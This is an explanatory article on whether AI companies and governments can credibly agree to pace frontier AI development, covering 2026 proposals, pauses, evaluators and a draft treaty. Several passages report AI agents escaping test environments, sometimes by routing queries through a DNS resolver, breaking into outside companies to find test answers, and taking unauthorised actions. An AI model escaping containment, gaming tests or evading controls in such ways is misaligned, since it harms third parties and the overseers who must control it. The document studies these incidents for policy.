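# Whether companies and states that both build and use AI can credibly agree to shared restraint

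## What it means to both build and use AI, and why restraint is being discussed

Under an agreement on shared restraint in artificial intelligence (AI), competing developers, or the governments that host them, all hold back from something each could do alone, such as training a stronger model. Older examples exist in arms control and environmental policy. AI developers had suggested the idea for years before the heads of four rival companies endorsed a slower pace on the same day in September 2026. The leading companies, above all OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are called frontier developers because they train frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. They sell access to these models and also use them in-house to write code, run experiments and build the next model. This in-house use makes a promise of restraint harder to give and harder to believe.

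A *builder-user* is a company or state that both makes AI and relies heavily on it. OpenAI is a clear example, because its researchers use its current models to help develop the next ones. *Restraint* means forgoing or delaying something an actor could do and would gain from, as when Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks in the summer of 2026. A *credible commitment* is a promise that others have reason to believe, because they would see if it were broken and whoever broke it would lose more than they gained. A developer's promise to keep its training runs under a certain size would be credible if inspectors could watch its data centres and a violation would end its supply of chips.

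*Burden shifting* is proposing a limit that is harder on rivals than on the proposer. For example, a company that never publishes the parameters of its models gives up nothing by proposing that nobody publish them. A *forum* is the setting of a negotiation, meaning who takes part, how they decide and what anyone can enforce. Chief executives could discuss a cap on training at a private meeting, and Congress could debate the same cap, but only Congress could write fines into law.

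### Companies that use what they sell

Most of what outsiders know about internal use, a developer's use of its own models, comes from figures the developers publish. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 4, 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent. A securities filing that Infobae covered in October put it at over 90% of code contributions for September. Part of the apparent rise since May could reflect a different way of counting, because the May figure covers lines merged into production, and Anthropic's leaders had already estimated 90% or more on a looser count that included scripts and experimental code.

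The share of code written by AI also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median respondent guessed that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The firmest number comes from a narrow test, repeated with each model, in which the model tries to speed up the code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

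OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, comes closer to measuring research itself. The company estimated how often its agents, models that carry out multi-step computer work by themselves, finished the research tasks its staff gave them. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of task, with agents succeeding in 79% of cases at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise may also come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

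People still supplied most of the ideas. According to Infobae, the researchers in charge of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited humans with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them described ideas they had worked out in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These answers are hypothetical and only roughly measure what a developer would lose by restricting its internal use of such agents, but they suggest the loss would be large.

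### Governments as customers and gatekeepers

States also build and use AI, though they build it less directly. Companies train the leading models in both the United States and China, so a state is a builder mainly because it hosts, funds or steers those companies.

In the American case, OpenAI's *AI as a scientific collaborator* (2026) names the Department of Energy and national laboratories among the company's research partners. Such a partnership falls short of dependence. But in the early summer of 2026, the same federal government was deciding who could have the newest models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and how officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. The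 government also wants American companies to win. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Treasury's position on a pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause".

China's local governments use Chinese AI models heavily. In February 2025, Chinese media reported that Futian, a district of Shenzhen, was using about 70 "AI civil servants" for office tasks, running on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The state also regulates the companies that make these systems. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require companies whose public services could sway opinion to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

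A government that both builds and uses AI has reason to want restraint because it is responsible for public safety, but a limit could also slow its own agencies or let a foreign rival catch up.

### What a limit touches

If a regulator forbids a developer to sell its newest model, the company loses revenue, but its researchers can still use the model to build the next one. The ban may even help them a little, since customers no longer compete with them for computing power. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that if rules cover only public models, "we may slow access without slowing the frontier", and that the strongest systems would then end up with a select few, out of reach of independent scrutiny.

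The restrictions described above mostly apply when a model is released. The American ones governed who could access finished models. China's Interim Measures expressly exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

By contrast, a limit on internal use slows the developer's own research at once, though customers might notice nothing for months. Altman and Pachocki (2026) argued in *Built for broad benefit* that research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, needs AI that can test ideas and find mistakes alongside human researchers. If they are right, the limit also slows the safety work it is supposed to protect. But a company that wanted to keep its agents for commercial reasons could make the same argument, and an outsider would have trouble telling whether its motive was safety or profit.

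The two kinds of limit also hurt different companies. A ban on sales does the most harm to a firm that depends on sales revenue, while a limit on internal use does the most harm to one that has handed much of its research to AI agents. This is a reason to ask which limit would affect the author of any proposal.

### From the June calls to the July escape

People were already discussing a slowdown before 2026. In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI raised the possibility of the whole field slowing down to study systems close to improving themselves, and it wanted frontier developers to agree on ways to reduce racing. It also wanted minimal new regulation for almost all uses of the models available at the time.

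The calls became more direct in June 2026. On June 4 Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same terms, each would have to be able to check the others, and the terms would have to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who judges. The company saw an enormous incentive to cheat, because a developer that continued in secret could take the lead. Four days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, called for an international organisation that could, among other things, slow frontier development when needed. The same document illustrates OpenAI's position as both a builder and a user of AI. The first of the company's three main goals is to build an automated AI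 researcher, and Altman and Pachocki wrote that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of its research alongside its staff.

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the open internet and broken into outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, and Modal Labs among them. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and went looking for the answers. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a separate case, which OpenAI had described on July 20. The company paused a pre-release model that had left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

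Two details of the Hugging Face incident matter for an agreement on restraint. First, one of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, but the more capable one was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a ban on sales would not have covered it. Second, Nolan reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. A developer can hardly tell the other parties to an agreement what its models have done before it knows itself.

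OpenAI's safety policy defines a "critical" level of risk at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. Several outside experts told Fortune that the incident may have reached that level. The policy leaves that judgement to OpenAI, which had not confirmed by the end of July that the level had been reached.

OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at the time (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). So a frontier developer can stop for a while on its own, even while competing with others. But the companies chose the length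 and scope of these pauses themselves, and competitors had no agreed way to check them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of ad hoc decisions. *Pacing* has become the usual term for deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development.

### The employees' statement

The word is common now in large part because of "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement that employees of the frontier developers published on July 28. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces it in full. The signatories write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that each company and country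 is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI research becomes automated, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now.

On the day of publication, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The list later reached at least 1,324 names, according to Willison. An early estimate based on LinkedIn headcounts put the share of staff who had signed at 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google, including DeepMind. These are small minorities, but the signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz found Elon Musk's xAI, by then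 part of SpaceX, conspicuously missing.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement within hours, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, so it was not a staff revolt against management.

The seventy early signatories who added public comments agree on little beyond the request itself. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, feared every path he could see that lacked a negotiated slowdown in the near future. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation at once because the risks were too serious for voluntary commitments.

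Several signatories had misgivings about pacing. Danny Sawyer of Google thought it would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but he signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the tools would not be "expansive or excessive". Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI in a few hands.

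They also disagreed about China. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Alex Zhao, also of OpenAI, thought American companies could coordinate fairly easily and that the arms race with China was the larger danger. Michael Thiessen of Google thought the Chinese were willing to collaborate and wanted to work with them.

Mowshowitz thinks the vague wording was deliberate and wise, because it allowed people to sign even if they doubted it was time for a slowdown. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, called it soft-pedalling. Both can be right. The signatures are good evidence that many people inside these companies expect research to be automated soon and want there to be a way to slow it down. But the text doesn't specify a limit, so the signatures are poor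 evidence of support for any particular one.

### From September to December

In early September, Pachocki called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). The same weekend, OpenAI published a post on how much AI was speeding up its research.

OpenAI also committed itself that month to working with other developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support.

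Then, within nine hours on September 12, the heads of four rival developers endorsed a slower pace. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei first published an essay in favour of pacing. Musk then wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Musk's support was surprising because his company had been absent in July. The midterm elections were 51 days away and members of Congress were pressing for action, so the four also had a reason to act before others might write the rules. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, their appeals were either an election-season stunt or a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules bent to suit the companies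 they govern.

A White House accord followed on September 29. On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4, offering to collaborate and listing objections to the measure OpenAI had suggested.

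## The view that shared limits can hold

The heads of the leading AI companies give similar reasons for wanting a shared limit. Each says their company would go slower if the others did. A developer that spends two months checking a model before using it loses two months to rivals that skip the check. If those rivals are also more careless, the world may end up less safe. A shared limit would remove this disadvantage because every company would lose the same two months, provided each could see that the others had stopped.

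In what game theorists call an assurance game, each of two developers likes joint caution best and being the only cautious one least. Neither gains by cheating if the other complies, so an agreement can hold once each trusts the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does best by racing while the other holds back, so trust isn't enough and the agreement needs penalties. The chief executives' public statements describe an assurance game, but Anthropic warned in June that a developer could cheat in secret and take the lead, which fits a prisoner's dilemma. That is why most people who think shared limits can hold also want outside checks.

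In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders suggested that the main developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year, with a new organisation to back the agreement. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett set out a scheme based on tests for dangerous capabilities. Whenever a model failed, its developer would pause certain work, and other developers would pause related work once they heard of the failure. All of them would resume only after putting adequate safeguards in place.

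In June 2026, Anthropic granted that a pause by a single developer would be easier to arrange than a coordinated one, but expected it mainly to change who was in the lead, according to CNA's *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development*. OpenAI complained of a related problem in a November post, saying that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

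### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei has published the most developed plan for a shared limit. One of the two reasons he gave for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that started the exchange of September 12, was that progress had become drastically faster since about the start of summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and in its full form a model would build its successor with no human involved.

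His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. He thought that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wanted every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it, and he acknowledged that Anthropic had had milder incidents.

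Amodei, who later favoured slowing down, thought the pause that campaigners called for in 2023 made little sense. The models of the time were too weak to show the behaviour that worried people, so researchers would have learned little about alignment from studying them. Current models do deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers can learn from them. He believed that an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

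His version of pacing also requires outsiders to confirm that companies are taking adequate time over safety. He proposed three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains models, as well as the finished models.
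2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The plan depends on the evaluators, because without them no company could check whether a rival was keeping its promise under the second step. There is a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside banks alongside the staff. Amodei's other reason came from Anthropic's own safety reports. The company already publishes hundreds of pages of them, but he conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line quoted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026).

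In passages quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he urged the companies to set voluntary standards in parallel with legislation rather than wait for it, and expected that to go better once evaluators were in place. His conditions on China were that the United States should keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of Chinese hands, and guard against the theft of models and their unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. Under this plan, China would accept a common limit while its rivals kept restricting its supply of chips, and it's hard to see what China would gain from that part of the bargain.

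### Five principles for a law, and why he rejects a pause

On November 30 Amodei turned the plan into an outline for American legislation. Its five principles, which Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*, would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it and before using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. The government, or testers it licenses, would examine models and could block both releases and internal training. The law would require embedded evaluators. A significantly more capable model could not help improve the next one until a waiting period had passed. Companies could not train or deploy models beyond set capability thresholds unless the models' safety and security had improved to match.

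Unlike the existing rules on releases, the waiting period restricts internal use but not sales. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days and compared the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project to test how much such a wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. A 60-day wait delayed it by about four months. The delay is short because researchers in the model keep working with the best system already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but the reasoning is simple and would apply in most other models. Four months is about a third of the shorter period Amodei had hoped for in September, so most of the delay would have to come from his thresholds.

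He also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and he opposed letting companies use compliance as a shield against lawsuits.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

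This view rests on his theory of how one careful company can change an industry, which he calls a race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field.

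Mowshowitz noticed that only one of the three reasons against a pause depends on who takes part. If China paused too, the worry about authoritarian states would mostly disappear, but the other two reasons would remain. He wanted to know whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, and presumed the answer was no. He also found no explanation of how Anthropic would discover that it could not build AI safely. These are fair questions, because in June the company had said that it would expect to pause temporarily if its rivals verifiably did the same. A temporary pause with agreed terms is compatible with Amodei's position, but anyone negotiating with Anthropic would need to know how long the pause could last.

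### Altman and Brockman's limits

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's proposal on the same day as Amodei's sequel. Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* quotes the two principles it rests on. The first is that there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive capability threshold.

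Supporters of limits relative to people argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. OpenAI wanted the first threshold to depend on monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing. It favoured perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the main measure alongside other tests.

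The proposal has large gaps. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be set, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to a developer that didn't. Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. Until someone fills in those details, developers can't earn trust by keeping the agreement, because nothing would count as breaking it.

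Amodei's waiting period is more specific than OpenAI's limits, but it slows the growth of capability without capping it. OpenAI's limits would hold capability at a certain level until safeguards caught up. Amodei's fifth principle also ties further progress to proof of safety, so an agreement between the two companies would most likely start there.

### Which steps rivals matched

The companies have also acted, and their actions are better evidence than their essays. Four steps between September and December allow a comparison.

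Anthropic promised on September 12 to admit embedded evaluators. Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same, while Musk endorsed Amodei's argument without committing his company to any policy, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. The White House accord of September 29 recommended similar steps to the whole industry. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI quantified the downside, which is mostly the risk of exposing trade secrets.

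Outsiders can partly confirm this step. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices. The following month, METR reported that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. But Mowshowitz judged that both companies had given evaluators less than the employee-like access they had promised.

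On November 22 (the date given by Anews), Jakub Pachocki called for shared measures of progress. He published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. OpenAI described the figures as commercially sensitive. Twelve days later, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and wrote that he was "responding in kind".

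This is the clearest case of one company responding to another, but it involved only disclosure, and neither company slowed down. Nobody outside the companies could check the numbers. As Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, the two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so a reader can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights.

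On September 20, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent queries to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, the service that turns website names into numerical addresses. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that this was the first escape OpenAI had disclosed since it tightened its controls in August. The company announced on September 25 that it had stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

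The pause covered reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks, and the company's internal use of its frontier models, so OpenAI went without its best research tools for 11 days. It later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman says that after the Hugging Face attack OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to a sprint to secure its systems.

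No rival is known to have paused alongside OpenAI. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, but OpenAI hadn't yet made its pause public, so the release wasn't a refusal to join. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, OpenAI would have told other developers at once, and they would have paused related work. Instead, they learned of the pause when everyone else did.

Outsiders could confirm little. The dates and scope of the pause come from OpenAI alone. But the research firm Transluce said it had found signs that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20, which suggests that outsiders can sometimes detect an incident. In a separate review, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The company told them it had patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified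 the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

On November 30 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay and the company would extend it if the work went badly. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. By then it had moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

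The 14-day wait is a small trial of the waiting period he wants in law. For two weeks after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security work can go ahead.

Amodei thinks six weeks is a lot, because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors seemed untroubled, with Anthropic's shares up about 8% in early trading that morning. But the stock was due to join a set of global indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy it.

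Critics thought the steps were too small. Gould and Bostock estimated the effect of a permanent 14-day wait at 37 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50 km/h. After the sequel, he changed the slower speed to 85 km/h.

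No rival is known to have adopted a similar delay in the days that followed. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay, Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

The delay is also hard to check from outside. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that nobody outside will see the day pretraining starts. The company also decides for itself which research counts as safety work during the 14 days. *Same Song, New Ticker* still accepts that Anthropic moved something. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on October 26, provides some support for the claim of a delay, because it already mentioned one of more than a month and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

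Of the four steps, rivals quickly matched the two that exposed information, at least on paper, but not the two that delayed work at the frontier. This shows that these companies watch one another closely and will accept some exposure when a competitor accepts it first, roughly as a race to the top predicts. It can't show that they would give up a lead together, because neither of the steps they matched required it.

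OpenAI and Anthropic each accepted some delay without waiting for the other, which also gives this view some support, since a company that cared only about winning would have been less likely to do so. But both had their own reasons to accept a delay. OpenAI had to repair a test environment that its agents kept escaping from, and Anthropic had to protect its valuable model weights, the parameters that make up a trained model, from theft. A company also gives up little by promising to slow down if others do, as long as nobody expects the others to slow down.

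### A draft agreement led by the United States and China

Governments might be able to make companies stop even if companies can't make one another stop, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted a treaty for this purpose. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) start from the premise that countries, like companies, lose ground to rivals that don't pause. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the rule elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up, probably in a couple of years.

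They therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition that eventually covers the whole world. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that governs the agreement, and each would also keep its own means of checking the other. The agreement would go much further than pacing by halting progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people go on using existing AI.

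The main limit caps the size of training runs, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run uses. The coalition would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The ceiling is low enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from early 2025, used about four times the proposed maximum, or 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

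To enforce the ceiling, the coalition would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which are widely used Nvidia chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips to tell whether their owners were training new models or running existing ones.

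A cap on computing power would not hold for long by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what now takes 10^26. The coalition would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, and check compliance through whistleblowers, intelligence work and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no way to make the cap last without it.

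They don't expect governments to sign all this at once. Like earlier arms control, the staged version begins with transparency and confidence-building measures, then adds the more demanding parts as political will grows.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement could fail in several ways. A country outside it could build superintelligence, or a member could run a secret state project. A member could also break the rules openly and, because it already had the chips, might succeed before others could intervene. A new method that needed far less computing power would get round the ceiling. Leaders who suspected a secret project abroad might abandon the agreement and race, even if no such project existed. Success would also have serious drawbacks. The United States would give up its technological lead, everyone would forgo some benefits of AI, and inspections could leak secrets.

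The most serious difficulty for builder-users has grown since 2025. The draft treaty restricts training but leaves the use of existing models mostly unrestricted. Its drafters warned that if models capable of substantially automating AI research already existed, governments would also have to control their use, which would require more invasive measures. OpenAI's agents, which already finish many of the shorter research tasks that staff give them, have brought that situation closer. A treaty that let companies run such models without restriction would leave them with much of the means to evade it.

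### How one state could make its restraint believable

A treaty needs at least two willing governments. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines what the United States could do by itself. In the paper, restraint means a promise not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other states, which is narrower than a promise not to build it. Patell and Guest worry that a rival that expected such threats might attack before the United States became too strong.

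The promise is hard to believe for two reasons. The first is the power shift problem. The United States is acting while other countries can still push back, so its current behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do once they couldn't. A penalty that looks heavy today might also seem trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. The second is the type shift problem. Governments and the people in them change, so a rival might believe the current president and still fear the next one.

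Patell and Guest draw on the theory of costly signals, actions that persuade because those who take them give up or risk something. A state can tie its hands by making a public promise, which would damage its reputation if broken. This works only if the damage is greater than what an aggressive government would expect to gain from cheating. Otherwise such a government could promise restraint, wait until it had the advantage and then break the promise. Ordinary reputational damage is unlikely to outweigh a decisive military advantage, and American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary.

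Other signals carry costs that a state bears whether or not it later keeps its word, either all at once or in instalments. The companies' steps fit this scheme quite well. Anthropic's six-week delay is a one-time cost, while its 14-day wait recurs with every new model. Both give rivals some information about the company's present intentions, but it could still race later if the prize became large enough. New leadership or shareholder pressure could also change those intentions.

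The stronger option is what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes breaking the promise very difficult or impossible. The measures they examine include hardware that keeps AI systems from having certain capabilities and, more speculatively, mechanisms that would degrade a system automatically. Such a guarantee doesn't depend on anyone's good intentions, so it would survive a change of government. But some versions need technology that doesn't exist yet, and all of them require a state to give up power it might later want. Measures that are easier to adopt, such as diplomacy or writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that guide a model's behaviour, are also easier to reverse. Patell and Guest would combine several of them.

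They are more hopeful about realistic cases than about the worst one. If a rival were certain that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power, they doubt that any of the readily available measures would fully reassure it. A real rival would probably be unsure whether such power is possible, whether the United States would get it, and whether it would use it to destroy anyone. In that case, the measures need only make attacking look worse than waiting until the rival catches up or finds some advantage of its own.

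## The view that competition will break any agreement

President Donald Trump answered the September calls for a slowdown by saying "Whoever wins AI, wins". According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China and thought a slowdown would put its lead at risk. Some analysts who worry far more than Trump about dangerous AI share his doubts about an agreement. They accept that a shared limit could make everyone safer but expect somebody to break it.

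### The administration's case

Trump disputes the danger as well as the remedy. He called the companies' warnings "a hoax". On a call with Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, he said that robots weren't going to take over the world. He thought the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

On September 26, after a three-day summit with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, Trump said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He also rejected combining efforts with China, saying "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he took the same position around the time he announced a voluntary accord with six American companies. In November he told Asian and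 Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026).

Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, says that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American companies to stay at the frontier. "We must stay ahead," he said in an interview reported in *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). If he is right, slowing down would weaken the country's defences while the attacks continue. The administration has also tried to hold China back. Four days before the interview, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

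Despite this refusal, the United States and China agreed in September to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. Trump also said he was open to "reasonable" rules, though not to ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. That may be why it was possible, since keeping a human in the chain of command doesn't require either country to give up any of its position in the AI race.

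Trump's allies also doubt that companies need an agreement. David Sacks told OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down by themselves if they were so worried, and added that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. House Speaker Mike Johnson called safety an obvious corporate responsibility. Beijing also rejects a slowdown, according to The Straits Times, so each government can cite the other as its reason to continue.

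### Why analysts expect cheating

Even people who want a shared pause admit it would be hard to enforce. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would favour a pause if he knew every competitor would join. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" in which both sides slowed down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men in *Racing to Ruin* and then ask what makes such an agreement hard to enforce.

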